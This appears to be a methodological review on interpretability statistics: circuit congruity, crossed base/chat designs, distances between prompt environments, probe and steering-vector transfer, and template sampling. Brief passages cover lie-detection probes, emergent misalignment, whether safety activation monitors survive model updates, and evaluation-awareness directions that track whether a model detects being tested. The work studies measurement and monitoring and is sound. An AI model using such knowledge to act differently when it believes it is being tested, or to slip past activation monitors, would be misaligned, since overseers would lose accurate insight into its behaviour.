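Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. They reason that if two models share an interpretation, every way of implementing one is also a way of implementing the other. Their test works as follows:

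1. Find the task's circuit in each model.
2. Make variants of model 1 by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Do the same for model 2.
3. Check whether model 1's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of model 2, where distance means how badly a linear map converts one set into the other.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, over many variants.

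If a and b are the shares of comparisons in which each model is closer to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |a + b − 1|

When each model's variants are no closer to it than the other model is, a and b are both about 0.5 and congruity is 1. When each model is always closer to its own variants, congruity is 0. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, congruity is 0.6. The formula also misleadingly gives a perfect score when a = 1 and b = 0, so it would be safer to report both shares.

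Sun and Toneva checked the method on six hand-built algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but 0.13 between them, in line with earlier circuit analyses.

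The IOI result is weaker evidence than the controlled one because models in a family also share training data and a general design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The small transformers that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on parentheses would make a better test, because some learned to count and others learned to match pairs, even though they had the same training data. The method also needs a reliable circuit for each model, and the guarantees Sun and Toneva prove become weaker when very different implementations fit one interpretation.

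*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. Models in the Qwen family compared numbers with similar, localised attention heads, while models from other families spread the comparison across more components and started it earlier.

### Crossing training stage with template

Comparisons of base and chat models often change both the fine-tuning and the prompt format. A base model normally continues plain text, while a chat model takes input with markers that separate the user's turn from its own. If a head matters in the base model on plain text but not in the chat model on formatted text, either the fine-tuning or the format could be responsible.

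A crossed design separates them. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could:

1. Write several sentence frames and fill them with the same nouns.
2. Prepare each sentence as plain text and in chat format, with the fragment placed at the start of the model's reply so that the next word is still the verb.
3. Run both models on both versions.
4. In each of the four cells, replace the head's output with its value from the same sentence with a subject of the other number. Divide the resulting change in the logit difference by the change from actually swapping the subject.
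5. Repeat with new nouns to measure the noise.

The division in step 4 matters because fine-tuning can make a model more or less confident overall. Here are some invented results:

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chat model | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The usual comparison, between the base model on plain text and the chat model in chat format, gives a drop of 0.40. The other two cells divide it into three parts. Fine-tuning lowers the head's share by 0.02 on plain text, and the format lowers it by 0.10 in the base model. The remaining 0.28 appears only when the fine-tuned model reads the chat format:

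(0.30 − 0.68) − (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.28

The head still plays its role on ordinary sentences, and fine-tuning mainly changed how the model handles agreement inside a chat. If the chat model had scored 0.35 on plain text and 0.25 in chat format, we would conclude instead that fine-tuning reduced the head's role by 0.35 in both formats, and that the chat format lowers the share by 0.10 in both models.

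Published studies cover only parts of such a table. Yao and colleagues tested their final Pythia-1B circuit on four kinds of sentence and on Wikipedia text, where patching it produced 78% to 89% of the effect of swapping the subject. They ran these tests only at the last checkpoint. Tsatsos gave the chat models prompts without the usual chat format, so those results belong in the plain-text column and don't show how the probes would do in a real chat.

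More prompts make the estimate in each cell more precise, but they can't show that chat fine-tuning in general has this effect, because the table still compares one base model with one fine-tune. To support that claim, the researcher would have to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and datasets and treat each training run, not each prompt, as one observation.

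## How can the difference between two environments be measured before the test?

Two environments can look very different and still be useless for an invariance test if the surface cue works equally well in both. A researcher can check for this in advance by measuring how the environments differ, but the standard measures combine many kinds of difference, most of which may have nothing to do with the rival explanation.

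### Standard distances

One approach is to train a classifier to tell the environments apart. The researcher mixes equal numbers of prompts from each, trains the classifier to identify the source, and records its error rate on held-out prompts. The proxy A-distance is

distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error)

The proxy A-distance between two environments is 0 when a classifier trained to tell them apart does no better than a coin flip, and 2 when it is always right. The distance depends on which features the classifier uses. Swapping the two names in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt leaves the word counts unchanged, so a classifier based on word counts gives a distance of 0, even though GPT-2 small has a separate family of circuits for each name order. A high distance shows only that the environments differ in some way, and a single word that gives away the environment is enough to produce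 it.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, k, which is a function that scores how similar two prompts are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are prompts from one environment, and y and y′ are prompts from the other. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product of two feature vectors, MMD is the distance between the environments' average vectors, so it misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. A Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference but may need a very large sample when the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

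Optimal transport distance is the lowest average cost of turning one environment's prompts into the other's:

W = minimum, over all ways of pairing x with y, of the average cost(x, y)

The researcher chooses how to measure the transport cost, for example as the number of words that have to change. With some choices, two environments can be close even though a classifier easily tells them apart. In the two-rule task of Makou and colleagues, prompts for the two rules differ only in the first token. The transport cost between the two sets of prompts is therefore one token, but the distance based on a classifier that reads this token is 2, the maximum.

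Researchers can also compare activations at each layer, usually by measuring the straight-line distance or cosine similarity between the two environments' averages. This shows how deep in the network a difference persists. For example, two languages may be far apart in the early layers and close together in the middle ones. But a large distance may lie along directions that the model doesn't use for the task.

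The choice of activation distance can change the sign of a result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlates activation distances with how evil a fine-tuned model's responses are. For a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on insecure code, straight-line distance and cosine distance gave correlations of opposite sign. In that model, straight-line distance measured little besides the overall size of the activations (the two had a correlation of 0.99 after binning).

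### A large distance that exposes nothing

In the subject-verb agreement example, M is 1 if the subject is plural and F is 1 if the most recent noun is plural. Suppose the model always uses M, and half the subjects are plural in every environment.

The first pair of environments is two templates. A classifier based on word counts identifies the template with 1% error, so the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96, close to the maximum. But F agrees with M in 95% of prompts in both templates. When the most recent noun is plural, the verb is plural 95% of the time in each template, so the most-recent-noun rule passes the invariance test.

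The second pair uses one template and one list of nouns. F agrees with M in 95% of prompts in one environment and 50% in the other. M and F are each 1 in half of the prompts in both environments, so their averages don't differ. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, therefore does no better than chance, and the distance is 0. (A linear rule that singles out one of the four combinations of M and F could reach an error of 0.3875, but logistic regression doesn't find it.)

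A classifier that uses M and F together can do better. It assigns a prompt to the first environment if M and F match and to the second if they don't. It is wrong on 5% of the first environment's prompts and 50% of the second's, so its average error is 0.275 and the distance is 0.9. This pair of environments does expose F, because the share of plural verbs after a plural recent noun falls from 95% in the first environment to 50% in the second.

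| Measure | Two templates | Agreement of 95% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A-distance, logistic regression on word counts | 1.96 | 0 |
| A-distance, logistic regression on M and F | 0 | 0 |
| A-distance, classifier on the pair | 0 | 0.9 |
| Transport distance, counting changes to M or F | 0 | 0.45 |
| Change in the share of plural verbs when F = 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

MMD behaves the same way. With M and F coded as −1 and 1, a dot-product kernel gives 0 for the second pair. Adding the product M × F as a third feature raises this to 0.9, because the product averages 0.9 in one environment and 0 in the other. Irrelevant features can also hide the difference. If the transport cost included prompt length, and one environment's prompts were ten words longer, length would add 10 to the distance, while the change in agreement would add only 0.45.

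A theoretical result in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang et al.) has the same implication. The paper models a spurious predictor as depending on the outcome Y, with an average level μ, a slope α and noise of variance σ², all of which can differ between environments. For a single spurious predictor, the condition for ruling it out is that α²/σ² differs between at least two environments. This condition doesn't include μ, so even a large change in a cue's average level doesn't help satisfy it.

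*Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments* (Yin, Wang and Blei, 2023) also requires environments that vary enough. Its method looks for coefficients that are a best fit for some subset of the predictors in every environment at once. With values of −1 and 1, the slope of the verb on F alone is 0.9 in both templates, so F would remain a candidate. In the second pair the slopes are 0.9 and 0, which eliminates F.

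### New inputs or a changed correlation

Research on how classifiers handle unfamiliar data distinguishes two kinds of difference. Diversity shift means that some inputs occur in only one environment. Correlation shift means that the same inputs occur in both, but go with different labels. Write z for a feature of the prompt, y for the right answer, and p and q for the probabilities in the two environments. Then

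diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values of z that occur in only one environment

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|, where the outer sum covers values of z that occur in both and the inner sum covers the answers y

If z is the template, the first pair has a diversity shift of 1, the maximum, and no correlation shift. If z is F, the second pair has no diversity shift and a correlation shift of 0.45.

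An explanation that holds under a large diversity shift works on new kinds of prompt. Only a comparison between environments with correlation shift can show that the model isn't relying on a particular cue. To calculate correlation shift, the researcher has to name the cue. No general distance can replace this step, since a prompt has countless features and any of them could be the cue.

### Measuring disagreement between the explanations

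The most useful quantity to measure is therefore how far the favoured explanation and its named rival disagree in their predictions. For agreement, a researcher can calculate it from the prompts alone:

1. State both explanations as rules that give a verb form for every prompt.
2. In each environment, take the prompts with F = 1 and find the share for which the favoured explanation predicts a plural verb. Do the same for F = 0.
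3. Compare these shares between environments. If the favoured explanation is right, the rival's relation to the verb will change by this amount.
4. Check that the planned number of prompts is enough to detect the change.

The last step can rule out a design before any experiment. If agreement is 95% in one environment and 50% in the other, about 12 prompts with F = 1 in each environment give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If agreement is 95% and 90%, the same chance requires about 430 such prompts in each.

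The overall rate of disagreement is not enough for step 3, because a change in the share of plural subjects can expose F even if that rate stays the same.

For an intervention, the researcher can count the patches for which the two explanations predict different results. Suppose the subject and the recent noun match in number in 95% of sentences. If the researcher patches between random singular-subject and plural-subject sentences, the recent nouns also differ in number in about 90% of pairs, so the predictions differ for only about one patch in ten. If the researcher instead pairs singular-subject and plural-subject sentences whose recent nouns match in number, the predictions differ for every patch.

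A probe that seems to detect lies might be detecting either false statements or statements that go against what the user expects. These usually coincide, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that separates them. It places true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that true statements go against expectations and count as lies.

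The only textual change was an added instruction, but the two accounts now led to opposite predictions for every statement. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect true statements.

### Has distance predicted transfer?

A measure of the distance between two environments would save the most work if it could predict, without a test, which probes, steering vectors or circuits will fail in a new environment. General similarity measures have mostly predicted these failures poorly.

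In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used eight simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming its opposite. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of one task, replaced the activations at the examples' answers with those from another task, and checked whether the model switched to the other task. Across 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the success rate correlated at −0.05 with surface similarity and 0.31 with activation similarity. Capitalisation and sentiment classification had a similarity of 0.97, but activations from one never made the model perform the other.

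Output format was more informative. Adding a full stop after the capitalised word was enough to prevent transfer between two versions of the same task. However, Cheng and Zhang saw that format mattered only after they had the results, and they tested most pairs on just ten inputs.

In their results, activations from the capitalisation task always made the model capitalise when it should have been doubling numbers, but the reverse never worked. The distances above can't predict this difference because they are all symmetric. The same problem affects circuits, since most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in only one direction.

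The evidence is similarly weak for steering vectors. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured how strongly a model already favoured the target behaviour under two prompt settings. Vectors tended to transfer worse when the difference between the settings was larger, but the rank correlation was only −0.26 in a Llama model and −0.46 in a Qwen model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but on average they steered the model about equally well on a common test format. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low similarities, because vectors built repeatedly from one prompt type had a cosine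 similarity above 0.99 at comparable sample sizes.

Comparisons of circuits give mixed results. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied tasks with a circular order, such as months, weekdays and clock positions. The task-specific circuits in a Qwen model shared few neurons (a median Jaccard index of 0.122), but activations from one task helped to repair another more than control activations did.

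Distance worked better when a single factor varied by degrees. In the box-retrieval task of Rai and colleagues, transfer weakened as positions in the list moved apart, so the number of places between two positions was itself a useful distance. Circuit overlap also fell with this distance, from between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divides addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. For each subtask, it ranks the connections in Gemma-2-2B by the effect of removing them, then correlates the rankings between subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks form about five groups. Problems with a longer first number are in a different group from problems with a longer second number, and swapping the numbers sometimes changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage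 points. The difference in rankings here reflects a difference in accuracy, but the study didn't test whether it predicts how well a circuit transfers. The grouping also depends on the threshold, since all the subtasks form one group at 0.4.

### Predicting the transfer of probes

The strongest correlation comes from comparing probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on each of their truthfulness datasets and compared every pair of probe directions, u and v, using

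similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

In the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, Σ is the covariance matrix of the test environment's activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUC when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

An example shows why the ordinary and weighted cosine similarities differ. Suppose two probes are u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), and activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The activations hardly vary along the second axis, so both probes rank prompts almost entirely by the first. The weighted similarity is therefore 0.998, while the ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which makes the probes seem nearly opposed.

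Ordinary cosine similarity between probes can make transfer look less likely than it is. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most of its truthfulness probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and that only aligned probes transferred. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that in simple networks, a probe for shape trained on red objects transfers to blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the angle alone predicts transfer less reliably.

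Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the comparison on 24 datasets and three models. The weighted measure explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%. They also derived the relationship mathematically. Let s be the separation between the two classes along the old probe's direction, in units of the spread within each class. Under their assumptions,

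AUC = Φ(s/√2) and similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 1, AUC is 0.76 and similarity is 0.45. If s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both depend on the same quantity, and their curves bend in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The weighted similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores in the new environment, and one of those probes has to be trained there. A researcher with the labelled data to train it could test the old probe directly, which makes the near-perfect prediction less useful. The relationship is also weaker for probes based on the difference between class averages, where the weighted similarity explained 79% of the variation. The measure is still a good way to explain why a probe transferred or failed.

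In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes in Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of these concepts covered several kinds of conversation. Checkervarty tried 118 measurements, most of them based on activations, to predict how much training data each kind would need. None met the study's criteria, and the best did worse than using the average for the concept.

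For all three concepts, the directions separating the two classes in different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular, but transfer varied widely. The table shows the median AUC when Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the others.

| Concept | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
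| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The transfer test on generated conversations ranked the concepts correctly for real conversations, but the angles between directions did not. A small pilot of the actual test may therefore be a better guide than a general distance measure, though three concepts are limited evidence.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the best example of predicting how much a change of environment will affect results. Duan trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two models, then measured how much AUC they lost after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, rarely lowered AUC much, but fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Duan also trained predictors to rank these losses using only information available before the update. When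 an update, concept or model was missing from their training data, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages over similar cases.

Most of this predictive power came from knowing the model, concept, layer and type of update, which gave a correlation of 0.67 in an ablation. Adding probe quality and measures of activation geometry raised it to 0.70. The predictions can help decide which probes to recheck first, but Duan stresses that they can't replace the check.

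In a less closely related example from neuroscience, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) predicts brain activity from language-model activations. Its predictors lost more accuracy between datasets when the main patterns in the activations transferred poorly (a correlation of 0.58). The correlation comes from 184 comparisons, which are not independent because they reuse the same models and datasets.

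### Avoiding a circular measurement

Measuring the distance between environments with the activations under test can determine the result in advance. Suppose a researcher testing a direction at layer 12 picks, from 20 templates, the two with the most similar layer-12 activations. The direction will probably behave similarly in both, because the researcher selected them for a similarity close to the one under test. For the same reason, picking the two most different templates makes a failure more likely.

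Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte computed their similarities on one half of the new environment's data and measured AUC on the other half. This prevents the same random noise from affecting both measurements, but both measurements still come from the same layer of the same model.

Measuring the difference at another layer gives more independence if that layer is far enough away, but the residual stream at layer 11 already contains most of what will be in it at layer 12. A different model doesn't share the quirks of the first model's training, though it may have learned similar representations from similar text. A measure based only on the text doesn't depend on either model, but it can miss differences that matter to the model. For example, word counts miss the order of the names in IOI prompts.

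When both explanations are rules about the text, measuring how much they disagree avoids the problem, because the researcher can calculate the disagreement from the prompts and their labels before running the model. The researcher can still use activation distances afterwards to investigate a failure.

### Checking the environments

A failed test will be hard to interpret if something else has changed between the environments, even if the explanations disagree strongly. One check is whether the task, including the form of the answer, is still the same in both versions of a prompt. The form matters because a single full stop blocked transfer in Cheng and Zhang's experiment.

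The model also has to be able to do the task in both environments. Cheng and Zhang used only tasks on which the model scored at least 96%. Duan decided before the main experiment to include only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original model, because a probe that never worked can't show whether an update damaged it. Setting such a threshold for a whole environment is safer than removing individual wrong answers, because removing them would select prompts by the model's output.

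The scale of the outputs and interventions should also be comparable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They patched grammatical number in Llama-3.1-8B, calculating the same features in two ways, and counted how often the patch made the model prefer the other verb form.

The reference method succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers gave the second method's patches the same total size as the reference patches, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one other. When they instead matched how much the patches changed the model's whole output distribution, the two methods agreed on every input. The researchers compared methods on the same inputs, but a fixed patch size could mislead a comparison between environments in the same way. Matching on the output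 is also risky, because it uses some of the behaviour that the test is meant to evaluate.

For probes, a researcher can balance the environments instead. *Fresh in memory* (2025) tests whether activations reveal which of two datasets a model saw more recently in training. To rule out simple differences in activation size or confidence, it sorts examples into bins by several statistics at once and draws equally from both datasets within each bin. Each added statistic multiplies the number of bins. Six statistics with three levels each give 729, so many bins may be empty or contain examples from only one dataset.

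The last check is a positive control, in which the researcher runs the same test on an explanation known to rely on a surface cue and confirms that it fails. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher could train a probe to read the number of the most recent noun and test whether that number's relation to the verb stays the same. The probe should pass on the two templates and fail when the noun's agreement with the verb drops from 95% to 50%. In work on evaluation awareness, Devbunova's standard probe could be the control, because the two-by-two study showed that it follows format.

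If the control passes, either the environments are too similar in the relevant respect or the test is too weak. In both cases, a pass for the favoured explanation is not evidence against the cue. The researcher should run the control, and change the environments if necessary, before looking at the main result.

A control for circuits needs a model with two mechanisms that the researcher already knows to be different. The two-rule transformers of Makou and colleagues served this purpose, and all six met detection criteria set in advance. The control also shows how much overlap to expect between separate mechanisms. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of the same sizes, so an overlap above zero does not by itself show that two circuits share a mechanism.

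## How many environments are needed, and how finely should they be cut?

The number of environments needed depends on the claim. A single well-chosen environment can rule out a named surface cue, as the sentences with coin-flip nouns did in the agreement example. Ruling out every combination of surface cues can, in theory, take thousands of environments. To claim that an explanation holds on nearly all templates, a researcher needs dozens of templates drawn at random from a stated population.

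### What theory requires

Adding an environment can only lengthen the list of causes that invariant causal prediction is able to identify, and with one environment the list is empty. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all the direct causes of an outcome, in a linear system with normally distributed noise, if any one of these conditions holds:

- For each candidate variable, there is an environment in which the researcher fixes that variable alone, at a value other than its usual average.
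- For each candidate variable, there is an environment that changes only that variable's noise.
- There are two environments, and the second changes the noise in all the candidates at once, each by its own random amount.

With ten candidate variables, changing one at a time takes ten extra environments, while disturbing all of them together takes one. An environment that changes only one direct cause will generally be enough to identify all the direct causes if that cause receives input from all the others. But environments that change only a variable unrelated to the rest of the system don't help identify the causes, however many of them there are.

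Environments can fail to help identify the true causes even when they change them. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y is the sum of X, Z and some noise, and Z equals −X plus its own noise, so X cancels out of Y. One environment has no intervention, another fixes X at 0, its usual average, and a third fixes Z at 0. If X and the noise in Z have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the invariance test, and the method identifies no causes.

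The method in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) needs less variation because it looks for the most predictive invariant relation rather than an intersection of sets, so two environments can be enough. Apart from degenerate cases, the environments only have to change the direct consequences of Y that aren't downstream of another direct consequence. Suppose Y is the output of an attention head that feeds heads B and C, and B also feeds C. Changing B is enough to show that neither B nor C is a cause of Y.

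### A bound that grows with the number of surface cues

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give a much less favourable result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study a method for training classifiers that is meant to find features on which the same decision rule is optimal in every environment. Their reasoning also matters for testing, because a researcher may fit a probe to several environments and then cite its success in all of them as evidence of invariance.

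In one linear model, some features keep the same relation to the label in every environment, while the averages of d surface features change between environments. With more than d environments, the method uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer, some solution uses surface features and predicts better in those environments than the invariant features alone.

To see why, suppose two surface cues, with equal and independent noise, both tend to be higher when the subject is plural. The table shows the average gap between plural and singular sentences.

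| Environment | Gap in cue 1 | Gap in cue 2 | Gap in their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each cue's gap changes between A and B, so a test of either cue alone would reject it. But the sum of the two cues has the same gap in both environments, so a probe that reads the sum would pass. Adding C makes the test reject the sum, and no other weighted combination of the two cues has the same gap in all three. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, so with d cues, some combination will usually pass a test with d environments.

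A probe on activations with thousands of dimensions has many ways to find such combinations. The bound doesn't apply when a researcher chooses an explanation in advance and tests it against three named cues. That test needs only enough variation to make each cue fail.

The bound also describes a worst case. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the training method, has a theorem that also requires many environments, but reports that two were often enough in its experiments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that a different algorithm needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d, if the variation in surface features differs randomly between environments. Their algorithm works in rounds:

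1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and covariances, given the label, match across the group.
3. Discard the rest, and repeat with a new group until only the invariant features are left.

A combination of surface features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Fitting all the environments together removes this protection against chance matches. Researchers can apply the same idea to a probe by fitting it on some templates and testing it on others.

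### Why the theorems don't give a number for language models

Most of these results assume linear relations, but a language model's attention and feed-forward blocks are non-linear. Gu and colleagues allow non-linear relations, but their method selects from a given list of variables, and their result about direct causes assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the non-linear case where a method has to learn its own features. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on almost all inputs like those in the training environments but relies on surface features elsewhere. It looks nearly perfect in training but is almost always wrong in a new environment that is far enough from the old ones and reverses the surface correlations. Adding more environments close to the existing ones wouldn't reveal this failure, so the range of environments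 matters as well as their number.

The theorems also assume that exact coincidences are too unlikely to matter, but such coincidences are common in prompts written by one team. For example, a single generator can give every topic the same rate of agreement between the recent noun and the subject. Researchers also cannot obtain d by counting the surface features of English text, or be sure that their list of candidates includes every cause.

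Activation patching comes closer to the conditions Peters and colleagues describe, since it can change one attention head at a time. GPT-2 small would need 144 such environments, one per head. But later components respond non-linearly, and backup heads may take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

### Sampling environments from a population

A claim about templates in general calls for a different calculation. Suppose a researcher draws n templates at random from a stated population and the explanation passes in all of them. If it fails on a share q of the population, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest q that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

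upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Templates tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An explanation that passes on all ten templates tested could therefore still fail on a quarter of all templates. With one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 39%. Missing real failures also raises the bound. If the test detects only 80% of them, the bound after ten passes is 32%.

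A good explanation can still fail on some templates. One that fails on 1% of them has only a 55% chance of passing 59 in a row, so it makes more sense to report the number of failures and the resulting bound than to require every template to pass.

The calculation requires a random sample from a population. The 15 templates used for IOI are not a random sample of English sentences, so 15 passes would not justify the 18% figure for English in general. A researcher could instead write a grammar that generates several thousand frames, or collect suitable sentences from a corpus, and sample at random from those. The result would apply to that grammar or corpus, so if all the frames put the names in ABBA order, it would not cover BABA order.

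Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare exceptions. Suppose only 3% of the frames in a corpus put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A random sample of 59 frames has a 17% chance of including none of them, in which case the most-recent-noun rule would pass every time. One environment built from such sentences would reveal the rule's failure. A study can include both random and targeted environments, but the targeted ones shouldn't count towards n, because the researcher didn't draw them at random.

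### More prompts per template don't replace more templates

Prompts from the same template are not independent, so 1,000 prompts from ten templates provide fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Counting them as 1,000 repeats a mistake psychologists made with words. They tested many people on a short list of words and generalised to the whole language, as though the list covered it. Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

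For a test on one model, write σ_T² for the variance of the true effect between templates and σ_P² for the variance between prompts from the same template. With T templates and P prompts from each, the average effect has

variance = σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(T × P)

More prompts per template shrink only the last term. Suppose σ_T is 0.5 and σ_P is 1.

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Standard error of the average |
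|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.116 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.059 |

Running ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 1,000 over 100 templates cuts it by almost two-thirds. An analysis that ignored templates would give the design in the top row a standard error of about 0.035. If the average effect in the population were zero, that analysis would give a false positive about two-thirds of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

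Forster and Dickinson's simulations of language experiments, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found inflation on this scale. In extreme cases, two common tests could exceed the intended false-positive rate by a factor of at least 10. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* concludes that a replication should use new stimuli, and often more of them. Replicating an IOI result on the original 15 templates can't show whether the result was peculiar to them.

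The model is also a sample. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a finding about one model may not extend to others, and adding more templates won't show whether it does.

### Thirty-six wrappers around the same text

Noël shows how much wording can affect comparisons between models. Researchers commonly measure evaluation awareness with a direction, computed as a model's average activation on prompts that announce a test minus its average on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then use the direction to separate two sets of held-out prompts, and the score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Researchers have used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

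Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, then crossed them to make 36 pairs, called wrappers. Every wrapper contained the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wrapper. It was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

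For example, one test framing described a trial monitored by an oversight team. The correlation was +0.94 when this framing was paired with a description of an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when it was paired with a description of a private everyday chat. Two published studies had found opposite signs for this relationship, and both results lie within Noël's range.

Correlations based on four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and calculated each wrapper's trend with model size in each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.874 after correcting for the smaller samples, so they mostly reflect the wrapper rather than the choice of scoring prompts. The directions also depended more on the wrapper than on the task texts. Two directions built with one wrapper from different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while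 directions from different wrappers averaged 0.37.

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variation in a score among its sources. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

reliability = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(k × n))

- σ_m² is the variance between models, which is what the researcher wants to measure.
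- σ_mw² is the interaction between model and wrapper. It is large when different wrappers rank the models differently. Averaging over k wrappers divides it by k.
- σ_mi² is the interaction between model and test items. Averaging over n blocks of items divides it by n.
- σ_res² is the remaining variation, which shrinks as either number grows.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and wrapper was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and items. The usual design, with one wrapper and one block of items, had a reliability of 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021.

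An unlimited supply of wrappers would raise it only to 0.541, short of the conventional standard of 0.80, because the interaction between model and items is too large with the number of items in Noël's study. The more hopeful figure of about nine wrappers depends on the charitable assumption that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102, but the same models' scores span only 0.023 when averaged over Noël's wrappers.

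Adding more wrappers also can't fix flaws in the prompts used for scoring. As described in the discussion of datasets, a classifier using only word counts separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with no intended meaning by randomly reversing the contrast within each pair of prompts. Depending on the model and prompt format, these directions had scores that were 70% to 116% of those for the published directions.

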